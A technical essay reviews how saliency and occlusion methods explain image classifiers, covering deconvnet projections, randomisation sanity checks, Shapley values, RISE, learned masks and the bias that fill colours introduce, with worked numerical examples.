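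For trained networks, the theoretical argument is weaker than for random weights, so the case rests on the experiments. Nie and colleagues picked two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, plotted the distribution of each unit's weights, and found the two distributions very similar. They infer that the modified gradients from any two units in that layer are nearly the same. But two units with the same distribution of weights can have their large weights on entirely different inputs.

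The largest experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random, made a picture from each class score, and measured the distance between the two pictures. In VGG-16, with both trained and random weights, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

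They also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda, designed to cause a misclassification, and VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two pictures stayed almost the same. A person comparing the two projections would not have known that the classification had changed.

These results are evidence against the deconvnet, but weaker evidence for the gradient. The gradient's pictures also differed greatly between classes in the random network, where the classes have no meaning, and noise that changes every time would score well on this measure.

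The two groups also disagree about the gradient. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as having observed that the gradient is sensitive to the class, but Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that its response depends "very weakly" on the class unit chosen. Both findings may be correct. Gradient maps are speckled, and two of them could highlight the same object while differing at almost every pixel. A viewer would then see the same object in both maps, even though the pixel-by-pixel distance between them was large. The two groups agree about the deconvnet.

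### Randomising the trained network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this concern into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. In a second version, they trained a network on shuffled labels. An explanation that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. The plain gradient passed the random-weights test, but guided backpropagation failed.

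Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the test on a wider set of methods, including the deconvnet. They also found a bug in the earlier code that kept guided backpropagation's pictures identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers, so the original results overstated the failure there. With the corrected code, guided backpropagation still ignored the later layers, and so did the deconvnet.

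Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation photographs, mainly with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They randomised the layers one at a time from the top down, and in a separate test compared the picture for the correct class with the picture for a random class. They measured similarity with SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical images. In the class comparison, the methods that failed scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

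Their main theoretical result concerns methods that share out a score among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. Some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation work this way. Going back through a layer then means multiplying the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, apart from some special cases. A matrix of rank 1 has the form $c\gamma^{T}$, so for any starting signal $v$,

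$$c\gamma^{T}v = (\gamma \cdot v)\,c$$

The result is always a multiple of $c$. The starting signal affects only its size and possibly its sign, and scaling for display removes the size.

The convergence can be fast. Take a toy network in which every layer uses the same matrix, and start from one of two classes, (1, 0) or (0, 1):

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^3=\begin{pmatrix}14&13\\13&14\end{pmatrix}$$

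The columns are the signals for the two classes. They start at right angles, and the angle between them shrinks to 37 degrees after one layer, 13 after two and 4 after three, when the columns are (14, 13) and (13, 14). Each new column is a positive mixture of the old ones, so it lies between them and the angle can't widen again.

The theorem does not cover the deconvnet. Its layers use the original weights, including negative ones, and the backward ReLU means no fixed matrix describes the whole backward pass. Sixt and colleagues therefore treat the deconvnet as a different kind of failure and refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis.

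Still, repeated rectification also makes signals more similar. Two unrelated signals in a wide layer have a cosine similarity near 0, where 1 means they point the same way. A ReLU sets their negative values to zero, so no term in their dot product is negative, and for Gaussian signals the similarity rises to $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. If the layers below have random Gaussian weights, it reaches 0.49 after a second backward ReLU and 0.60 after a third. Trained weights may give different figures, but the calculation shows how the signal can become less dependent on the starting unit even when no matrix has rank 1.

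Both problems come from suppressing negative signals. Of the modified methods Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT passed. It compares the photograph with a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it works back through the layers to the pixels. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed in the same way as the others.

### Whether randomisation is a fair test

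An explanation could stay the same for a legitimate reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of MNIST, whose small images each contain one handwritten digit on an empty background. A trained network has to rely on the digit, and a random network also responds to it because the image contains nothing else. A perfectly faithful method would then highlight the digit for both networks and fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same thing happens with ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object.

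In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of replacing a trained network by a random one as an average over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the picture that a method produces for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test in effect uses only tasks like ordinary digit recognition, where the trained and random networks may well give the same picture.

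So they built tasks in which a trained network and a random one should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added shapes to the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. They also put pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from one group of classes. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 0.77 on these pairs. In all these tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different pictures for the trained and the random network. In the tasks with two objects, it highlighted the one that determined the label, as the plain gradient did.

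This is a good objection to using one failed randomisation test as proof that a method's output doesn't depend on the network. It also fits what Nie and colleagues found, because guided backpropagation depends on the convolutional layers, and training on a new task can change those. If that training makes the network insensitive to baboons, many of the units that responded to them may become inactive, and the forward masks would then remove the baboon from the picture.

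But the objection does little to defend the deconvnet. Yona and Greenfeld tested only the gradient and guided backpropagation, and the deconvnet lacks the forward masks that may explain the good result. Their experiments also compare pictures from different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues compared pictures that start from two class scores in the same network. The confounder that Yona and Greenfeld identify does not arise in that comparison, because the photograph and the network both stay the same.

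Two classes may still depend on the same part of a photograph. If the only object is a dog, its face might matter to every class, raising the score for "Pomeranian" and lowering the score for "keyboard". A faithful explanation would then highlight the face for both classes, but it would also have to show that the face is evidence for one and against the other. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation are poorly suited to this because they remove negative signals at every ReLU, as classes A and B in the eight-filter example illustrate.

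Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that a method explains the network. A method that generated random noise using the network's weights as the seed would pass easily and explain nothing. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully controlled version of the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Failing the class comparison is more informative, because a picture that is nearly the same whichever class it starts from cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another.

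### What a projection can still show

A deconvnet picture does very little to explain the classifier's decision, even when a software library starts the projection from a class score. It is less clear whether the picture explains a unit's activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the choice of starting unit mattered least in the deepest layers, so projections from early layers may be more informative. The picture also shows edges and textures that the lower layers passed upwards, within the region of the photograph that a unit at that position can depend on.

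That is useful for finding a fault such as aliasing, which affects many units at once, but much less useful for telling one unit from its neighbours. Part of the region's apparent location comes from the network's layout, and the detail inside the region may look the same for every other unit at that position.

Zeiler and Fergus's conclusion that one of their layer 5 feature maps responds to grass depends on whether the grass in its projections came from that map or from the switches. If it came from the switches, projections from other feature maps at the same positions in the same photographs would have shown it too. The AlexNet result makes this a serious possibility but does not settle it. Mahendran and Vedaldi's deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the 2013 ones, perhaps because Zeiler and Fergus used a customised network, but Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain a copy to check.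 Anyone with the network can test this by projecting from a second feature map at the same position in each of the nine photographs. If grass appeared only in the projections from the first map, that would be evidence about that map.

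## What does an occlusion map measure?

Whereas a deconvnet needs only one forward pass, an occlusion map comes from running the network many times, on altered copies of the photograph. Write $x$ for the photograph, $f$ for the output of interest, and $x_P$ for a copy in which a fill, such as uniform grey, replaces the pixels of patch $P$. The map gives each patch the value

$$D(P) = f(x) - f(x_P)$$

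If the probability of "Pomeranian" is 0.90 for the original image and 0.25 with the dog's face covered, the patch over the face gets 0.65. A negative value means covering the patch raised the output. Zeiler and Fergus plotted $f(x_P)$ rather than the difference, which carries the same information because $f(x)$ is the same for every patch.

An occlusion map takes one forward pass for each position of the square, plus one for the original image. A 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has $(224-32)/8+1 = 25$ positions in each direction, or $25 \times 25 = 625$ in total. Moving the square one pixel at a time would give 37,249 positions. The procedure needs no access to weights or activations, so it works the same way on a vision transformer as on a convolutional network.

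### The effect of one patch

Covering a patch is an intervention that leaves the other pixels and all the weights unchanged, so any change in the output must come from the covered pixels. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) therefore describes these changes in output as causal effects, which a projection does not measure.

But $D(P)$ measures only the effect of replacing one patch with one fill in one photograph, while everything else stays the same. A different fill may give a different number. $D(P)$ is also a single value for the whole patch, so if the patch covers an eye, some fur and part of a collar, the map does not separate their effects. The most serious limitation is that the map does not show what would happen if a second patch were covered too.

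This effect is also easy to confuse with the usefulness of the information in the patch. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) mention the option of removing a feature and retraining the classifier without it, but rule it out as infeasible for deep networks. Retraining would also test whether a new network can do without the feature, rather than whether the original network uses it. If a new network trained without faces learned to recognise Pomeranians by their tails, that would not show that the original network ignored their faces.

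### Patch size and stride

Suppose an output depends on a single pixel. Every 32-by-32-pixel patch that covers the pixel causes the same drop in the output, so a map with a stride of 1 shows a block of 32 by 32 positions instead of a point. A smaller stride samples this blurred map more densely, but only a smaller patch makes it sharper.

A patch can also be too small. An 8-pixel square covers about 0.1% of a 224-pixel image, compared with 2% for a 32-pixel square, and may leave most of an eye visible. Zintgraf and colleagues varied the patch size on AlexNet, using a version of occlusion that replaces each patch with sampled content. They were surprised that removing even one pixel had a measurable effect, but the signs of such effects were hard to interpret. Larger patches made the maps smoother, and very large ones made them blurry. They chose 10 pixels as a good compromise between sharpness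 and smoothness, which is a judgement about how the map looks.

The maps for different patch sizes were also not simply averages of one another. If the effects of pixels added up, the effect of a large patch would be the sum of the effects of the small patches inside it. In a real network they do not add up, so a map made from single patches can be badly misleading.

### Redundant and jointly needed cues

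Suppose a score depends on two regions, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when covered. If the score is $\max(a,b)$, either region is enough, as when a photograph contains two dogs and the network can recognise the class from either. If the score is $\min(a,b)$, the network needs both, as it might need a horse and a cart for the class "horse cart". The table adds a third score, the average of $a$ and $b$. Its middle columns give the drop in the score.

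| Score | Cover $a$ | Cover $b$ | Cover both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\min(a,b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The occlusion map for $\max(a,b)$ is blank, although the score depends entirely on the two regions. A value of zero therefore does not prove that the network ignores a patch. For $\min(a,b)$, each region gets full credit, so the values add up to 2 although the score is 1. This means we cannot read the values as shares of the output.

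A larger patch helps if the cues are close together. For instance, a 32-pixel square can cover both eyes of a small dog. If the cues are 100 pixels apart, the square must be more than 100 pixels wide to cover both, and a 128-pixel square hides a third of the photograph.

The Shapley values in the last column come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are regions. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. With two regions, the Shapley value of $a$ is

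$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\big[v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\})\big]$$

This is the average amount that revealing $a$ adds across the two orders of revealing the regions. For $\max(a,b)$ it is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0$, and for $\min(a,b)$ it is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1$.

The formula follows from four requirements. The credits must add up to the difference between the scores of the fully visible and fully covered images. Regions with identical effects must get equal credit, and a region that never changes the score must get none. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each region's credit must be the sum of its credits for those two scores. These rules are reasonable choices about how to divide a payoff fairly, but they aren't derived from the network. The calculation also assumes that the network's output is meaningful when most of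 the image is covered.

Shapley values fix the blank map, but they are 0.5 and 0.5 for all three scores in the table, so they don't show whether covering one region would leave the score unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero. The quantity $v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$ is −1 for redundant cues, 0 for independent ones and 1 for jointly needed ones, so it does distinguish the three scores. But 625 patches form 195,000 pairs, and pairs do not capture redundancy among three or more cues.

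Exact Shapley values require even more computation. A coarse 7 by 7 grid has 49 regions and $2^{49}$ combinations, or about 563 trillion, so practical methods have to sample or approximate. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) write in *SUNY* that methods inspired by Shapley values are either too slow or show only roughly where the important regions are.

### Class scores and probabilities

An occlusion map can also mislead because of the output it records. If two classes have scores of 5 and 3, the first has a softmax probability of 0.88. If covering a patch raises the second score to 5 and leaves the first unchanged, that probability falls to 0.5. A map of the first class's probability gives the patch a value of 0.38, which looks like evidence for the first class, although the patch actually contained evidence against the second. A map of the first class's score gives the patch a value of zero.

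Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities. In their photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, "tennis ball" became the most probable label when the square covered the dog's face but not the ball. The probability map alone doesn't show how much the score for "tennis ball" contributed to the drop in the probability of "Pomeranian".

A map of the probability is sometimes more useful than a map of the class score. If a classifier has two classes with scores of 5 and 3, and covering a patch lowers them to 3 and 1, the patch gets a value of 2 in a map of the first score, but the first class's probability stays at 0.88 and the decision doesn't change. A map of the class score therefore shows what supports one class, while a map of the probability shows what distinguishes that class from the others. Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an elephant whose three highest-scoring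 classes are all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three class scores look alike because similar features support each class. The maps for the three probabilities differ, and they show that the ears distinguish the classes. Either map can be faithful if the caption identifies the output being mapped.

A large change in a class score can also have little effect on a probability near 1. If two classes have scores of 5 and 3, lowering the first score by 3 cuts its probability from 0.88 to 0.27. If the scores are 12 and 3, the same drop cuts it only from 0.9999 to 0.998. A confident network can therefore produce a nearly blank map even when a patch strongly affects the class score.

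Prediction difference analysis, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, addresses this compression by comparing log-odds. If $p$ is the original probability and $p_P$ the probability without the patch, the patch gets

$$\log_2\frac{p}{1-p} \;-\; \log_2\frac{p_P}{1-p_P}$$

With two classes, the log-odds are proportional to the difference between the scores, so the loss of 3 points counts for 4.3 bits in both cases. The patch that only raised the rival's score still gets 2.9 bits, so the method removes the compression but not the rival's influence. The sign can be informative. In a photograph that GoogLeNet correctly labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face was evidence for the label and parts of its body were evidence against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the body was probably evidence for "white wolf", the class in second place.

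The method also replaces the single grey fill with an average over ten samples from a statistical model that predicts the patch from the surrounding pixels. This changes what the map measures, because a patch now gets a high value only if it affects the network's output and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A patch of feathers surrounded by feathers will get a low value, however much the network relies on feathers, because the samples replace it with similar feathers.

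Prediction difference analysis still removes one patch at a time, so its map for two distant, interchangeable cues is as blank as before. It is also slow, and Zintgraf and colleagues report 20 minutes per image for AlexNet and 70 for VGG. A 10-pixel patch has 46,225 positions in a 224-pixel image at a stride of 1, and ten samples for each require 462,250 forward passes. They support their claim that the maps are better with example pictures, including 34 randomly chosen photographs, but readers can mostly judge only whether a map is plausible from such examples.

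### Covering many regions at random

To detect redundant cues, an experimenter has to cover several regions together. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this with random masks. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid in which every cell is 0 or 1 with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, crop it at a random offset and multiply the photograph by it, which dims about half of the picture towards zero. They run the network on thousands of these masked copies and give pixel $\lambda$ the value

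$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,f(x \odot M)\;\big|\;M(\lambda) = 1\,\big]$$

Here $M$ is the random mask, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the photograph pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that if we ignore the masks' soft edges, this expression is the average prediction over the masks that keep the pixel.

We can see what the averaging achieves by adding to the two-region example a third region, $c$, that has no effect on the score. For $\max(a,b)$, the value of $a$ is 1, because the score is always 1 when $a$ is visible. The value of $c$ is 0.75, because at least one of $a$ and $b$ is visible in three quarters of the masks. Plain occlusion gave $a$ the same value as an irrelevant region, whereas RISE gives it a value 0.25 higher. For $\min(a,b)$, the values of $a$ and $c$ are 0.5 and 0.25, so the gap is again 0.25.

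RISE therefore detects redundant cues, but like Shapley values it cannot distinguish them from jointly needed ones. Irrelevant regions also get values well above zero, so only differences within a map are meaningful. The gap between redundant cues and irrelevant regions shrinks as redundancy grows. With four interchangeable cues it is about 0.06, which random variation between masks could hide more easily. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size, and that the method requires a lot of computation. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

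"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compares RISE with ordinary occlusion by a 64-pixel square moved at a stride of 8 pixels. Its deletion test removes pixels from most to least important according to the map and measures the area under the class probability curve, where lower is better. Its insertion test adds pixels to a blurred copy of the image in the same order, and a higher area is better.

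| Network and map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| VGG16, occlusion | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| VGG16, RISE | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE scores better on every measure, but the comparison favours it somewhat. The deletion test removes many pixels together and sets them to a constant, much as RISE does when it builds its map. Petsiuk and colleagues also report only one size of occluding square, 64 pixels, which is coarse for ranking individual pixels.

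Another example from the same paper better illustrates what these maps are good for. ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contained few black sheep. Anyone could test the idea by covering that sheep and checking whether the model still detects a cow.

### Learned masks

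Random masks spread their effort over combinations that mostly do not matter. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the informative combination directly. They describe two games. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class probability collapse, and the preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps it high. In the deletion game, a mask $m$ has a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) at each pixel, and the search minimises

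$$\lambda\,\lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

where $\Phi(x;m)$ is the photograph with the mask applied, usually by blurring, and $f_c$ is the probability of the class. The first term penalises the size of the removed region, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Gradient descent adjusts the mask over 300 steps, so this method needs gradients from the network, which plain occlusion does not.

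With the two-region scores, the games have different answers:

| Score | Smallest deletion | Smallest preservation |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | both regions | either region |
| $\min(a,b)$ | either region | both regions |

Playing both games therefore separates redundant cues from jointly needed ones, which Shapley values and RISE do not do. But each game alone has a case with two equally good answers, and the search returns only one. Someone who sees only that mask would wrongly conclude that the other region does not matter.

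The search can also find masks that rely on quirks of the network. In early attempts, the mask for a cup added structured swirls along its rim, and another mask drew sharp marks in the sky instead of removing the pole that the network had recognised. Both masks lowered the probability, so they revealed a causal effect, but that effect doesn't explain how the network handles ordinary photographs. Fong and Vedaldi discouraged such masks by using a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalising rough edges and shifting the mask randomly during the search.

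On GoogLeNet, the learned masks produced smaller boxes than other methods did when the goal was to suppress the class by 80, 90, 95 or 99% by blurring the box. This success was likely because the search for a mask optimises nearly the same thing. A test on an image of a truck is more persuasive. Another heatmap method had highlighted the truck's back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered it sharply.

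Learned masks did better than plain occlusion on one test and worse on another. When Fong and Vedaldi used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate was 43 to 44% for learned masks and 49 to 51% for occlusion. In the pointing game, which counts how often the strongest point of a map falls on the right object, occlusion scored 44.5% on the COCO photographs and learned masks scored 37.5%. Varying the size of the occluder from image to image gave 42.3%, slightly worse than a fixed size. Both tests measure agreement with human outlines, and Fong and Vedaldi did not expect a method that seeks the smallest decisive part to do especially well on them.

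A more serious weakness is that the 2017 masks handle redundancy poorly. In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi report that the masks consistently form one connected blob and miss additional objects of the same class. The deletion game should handle such cases, for example two dogs on opposite sides of a photograph. They attribute the single blob to the smoothness penalty and suspect that the conflict between the penalties also makes some masks unstable.

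Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove that conflict by fixing the area. For each of six areas, from 5 to 80% of the image, they search for the smooth mask that keeps the class score highest:

$$m_a = \underset{m:\ \text{area}(m) = a}{\arg\max}\; f(m \otimes x), \qquad a^* = \min\{a : f(m_a \otimes x) \ge f(x)\}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that the mask keeps part of the photograph and blurs the rest. The explanation is the smallest mask for which the masked photograph's score matches the original's. Because $f$ is the score before the softmax, a rival class cannot affect the result. In one photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole photograph, and blurring the best 20% reduced the score to about that of a completely blurred image. That region was therefore close to both sufficient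 and necessary.

Fong and colleagues argue that an extremal mask is especially informative because no smaller mask does as well. That is true only if the search has found the best mask for each area, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. The search also tries only six areas, so a smaller mask of an untested size might do as well. They found that the score rose consistently with area, up to the chosen mask, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation photographs. A search that often got stuck would probably have produced more exceptions. Each area takes 1,600 optimisation steps, so one explanation takes 9,600.

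The preservation game could still omit one of two interchangeable cues. In practice, the new masks pick out several objects of the same class, perhaps because two objects usually score higher than one, so keeping only one would not match the original image's score. That would make the score closer to a sum than to a maximum. Randomising the convolutional layers also changes the masks. When only the fully connected layers are randomised, the masks can still resemble the object because the convolutional layers still respond to it. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's objection to randomisation tests.

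### Searching for sufficient regions

Other methods select whole regions one by one. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) describes an early example from 2015 by Bolei Zhou and colleagues. Their method divides a photograph into segments, deletes the segment whose removal lowers the class score least, and repeats until the network misclassifies what is left. The regions can have any shape, so the method isn't limited to a fixed square. But for $\max(a,b)$ it deletes one cue without lowering the score and keeps the other, so the result is a sufficient set rather than a list of everything the network uses.

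Xuan and colleagues measure sufficiency and necessity separately. For a set of regions, necessity is the share of the class probability lost when they remove the set, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they keep only the set. For $\max(a,b)$, region $a$ has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. For $\min(a,b)$, the values are reversed. Reporting both values for each region therefore distinguishes cases that would look the same with only one.

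Their full method considers groups of regions and divides each group's effect equally among its members, which can give credit to a region only because it was grouped with regions that mattered. To limit the number of groups, it first keeps only the regions that look relatively necessary on their own. That step may reintroduce the original fault, since each of two interchangeable cues looks unnecessary on its own. The measured outcome is still a probability, so rival classes still influence it.

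Recent methods choose regions by optimising a submodular score, meaning one with diminishing returns, where a new region adds less if the set already contains similar ones. Under certain conditions, a greedy search, which always adds the best next region, comes provably close to the optimum for such a score. The score $\max(a,b)$ has diminishing returns because $b$ adds nothing once $a$ is visible, but $\min(a,b)$ does not, because each region adds something only when the other is already visible. The score $\min(a,b)$ therefore gives a greedy search no basis for choosing either region first.

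Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, report that existing methods of this kind often select many redundant patches. They also tested the methods on pairs of datasets, such as two collections of bird photographs, where one resembled the training data and the other did not. Insertion and deletion scores fell by up to 40% on the unfamiliar data, and the selected regions often included fragments of background.

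Gupta and colleagues' own objective adds up four terms. One penalises redundant regions, one favours regions that resemble the target class, and one favours regions that matter jointly, which could help with cues like those in $\min(a,b)$. The fourth favours regions for which the output stays stable when random noise perturbs the network's weights. They report better scores on both familiar and unfamiliar data. However, the more terms an objective has, the less its result resembles a single causal effect. A region may enter the explanation because it differs from the regions already chosen, or because the output for it stays stable across slightly different networks. Neither reason shows how much the original network's output depends on that region. Covering the selected regions and running the original network again would measure this dependence directly.

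## Does the grey square itself change the answer?

An occlusion map records the combined effect of removing some pixels and putting grey ones in their place. A convolutional network cannot treat the grey square as a gap, because its filters need a number at every position. It processes the uniform grey just as it does fur or grass, and the sides of the square just as it does any other edges.

The grey square can change the classifier's score by adding an edge that was not in the image. Suppose a row of six pixels shows clear sky, with values 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, and one unit detects steps up in brightness, with activation $\text{ReLU}(x_{i+1}-x_i)$ between neighbouring pixels. Every activation is zero. Covering the middle two pixels with a grey of 4 gives 8, 8, 4, 4, 8, 8, which raises the activation at the square's right edge to 4. If that unit lowers the score for "airliner", the occlusion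 map gives the patch a positive value, as though the sky had been evidence for an airliner. A fill of 8 would have changed nothing. Conversely, if the covered pixels already had the value 4, the map would show zero there, however much the network relied on them.

A photograph partly covered by a grey square is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the network's training images. Training did not teach the network what to output for such an image, so a change in the output may come from the square's colour, edges or shape rather than from losing what the square hides.

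### Crosswords and mazes

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much this matters on 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They divided each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide, and removed more and more of the 196 patches. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

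They painted the patches black for the ResNet but removed them for the transformer. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can delete some without changing the positions encoded in the rest.

In one example, the ResNet classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The transformer still answered "flatworm" or a reasonable alternative, "sea slug". When half of each photograph in the whole set was removed at random, the ResNet's answers were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

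The ResNet's answers changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first, which should have done little harm if lost content explained the errors. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the new answers were mostly unrelated to the original class, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The patches were ranked by a saliency map, which is only a rough guide to what the network needed. But however the patches were ranked, the errors themselves are good evidence against that explanation, because missing content would not explain why the network calls a flatworm a crossword.

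The comparison changes both the network and the method of removing patches, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with patches painted black. It still showed much less bias than the ResNet, so part of the difference comes from the network. Deleting tokens instead reduced the bias further. VGG-16 and Inception-v3, two other convolutional networks, behaved like the ResNet.

These results apply most directly to methods that cover many regions at once, such as RISE with its random masks. Many of the printed examples have 75 patches missing, or 38% of the image, whereas Zeiler and Fergus covered a single square, which does not look like a crossword. The bias persisted with patches of up to 56 pixels, though it was weaker for very large ones.

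Jain and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary occlusion. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs of everyday scenes in the COCO dataset and checked whether the networks still listed the same other objects. The ResNet's lists changed more than the transformer's. Some of those changes may reflect lost content, since a person in tennis clothes is real evidence for a racket. The experiments show that a fill can almost certainly change the answer, but not how much of a typical one-square occlusion map comes from the square itself rather than from the content it hides.

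### A real effect that people misread

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the drop in the output is real even if covered inputs are unfamiliar to the network, since the experimenter changed only the pixels. They argue that for a single trained network, the cause of the drop is unambiguous. Asking what would have happened if covered inputs had been familiar means asking about a different network, trained differently.

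When people hear that a feature is "important", they expect to learn how the network has come to use it as evidence. But for an unfamiliar input, the output also depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned because they convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

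Their example is a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To measure the importance of a word, an experimenter replaces it with a special "mask" token and takes the difference:

$$\text{importance} = f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask})$$

The mask never occurred in training, so nothing in the data determined $f(\text{mask})$. Suppose two training runs both produce 0.98 for "excellent", but one produces 0.20 for the mask and the other 0.90. The importance of "excellent" is 0.78 in the first run and 0.08 in the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about the word. The problem is milder for a photograph with one grey square, because most of the image still resembles the training data.

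### Other colours, noise and blur

Changing the colour does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues repeated their tests with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely matched those for black.

Jain and colleagues also tested how much the fill colour changes an explanation. They used LIME, a widely used method that hides random regions of an image and fits a linear model to predict the class score from the regions left visible. The model's weights are the explanation. They ran LIME with eight fill colours, using 1,000 altered copies per explanation, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the lists overlapped little more than randomly generated ones, so switching from black to white squares would give a largely different explanation of the same decision. The transformer's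 lists agreed perfectly when Jain and colleagues deleted tokens, but only because no colour entered the calculation.

Jain and colleagues report that Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) had found the same sensitivity in integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the photograph, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero even if the network recognises the object by its black fur. Occlusion with a black square would also miss the fur, because covering black pixels with black leaves the image unchanged.

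Blurring part of an image changes it less than covering it with a grey square. In the six-pixel example, blurred sky is still sky, so no false edge appears. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that there is no agreement on the best way to erase information from an image, and suggests blurring and inpainting as good candidates. Jain and colleagues found that blurring reduced the bias in ResNets without removing it. But they could still roughly tell the class of a photograph after blurring all of it, so a network might do the same. Blurred grass is still green, so a network that recognises a class by its green background may lose nothing. A low value on a blur-based map can therefore mean that the evidence survived the blurring.

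### Filling the hole with likely content

A generative model can paint something realistic into the hole, as Chang, Creager and colleagues do in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2019). If $z$ is the generated content for patch $P$, and the model draws it to suit the rest of the photograph, $x_{\setminus P}$, the value of the patch becomes

$$D_{\text{gen}}(P) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x_{\setminus P})}\big[f(x_{P \leftarrow z})\big]$$

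where $x_{P \leftarrow z}$ is the photograph with $z$ in the hole. A good generator leaves no visible square and no false edges, but, like the sampling in Zintgraf and colleagues' method, it may well put the evidence back.

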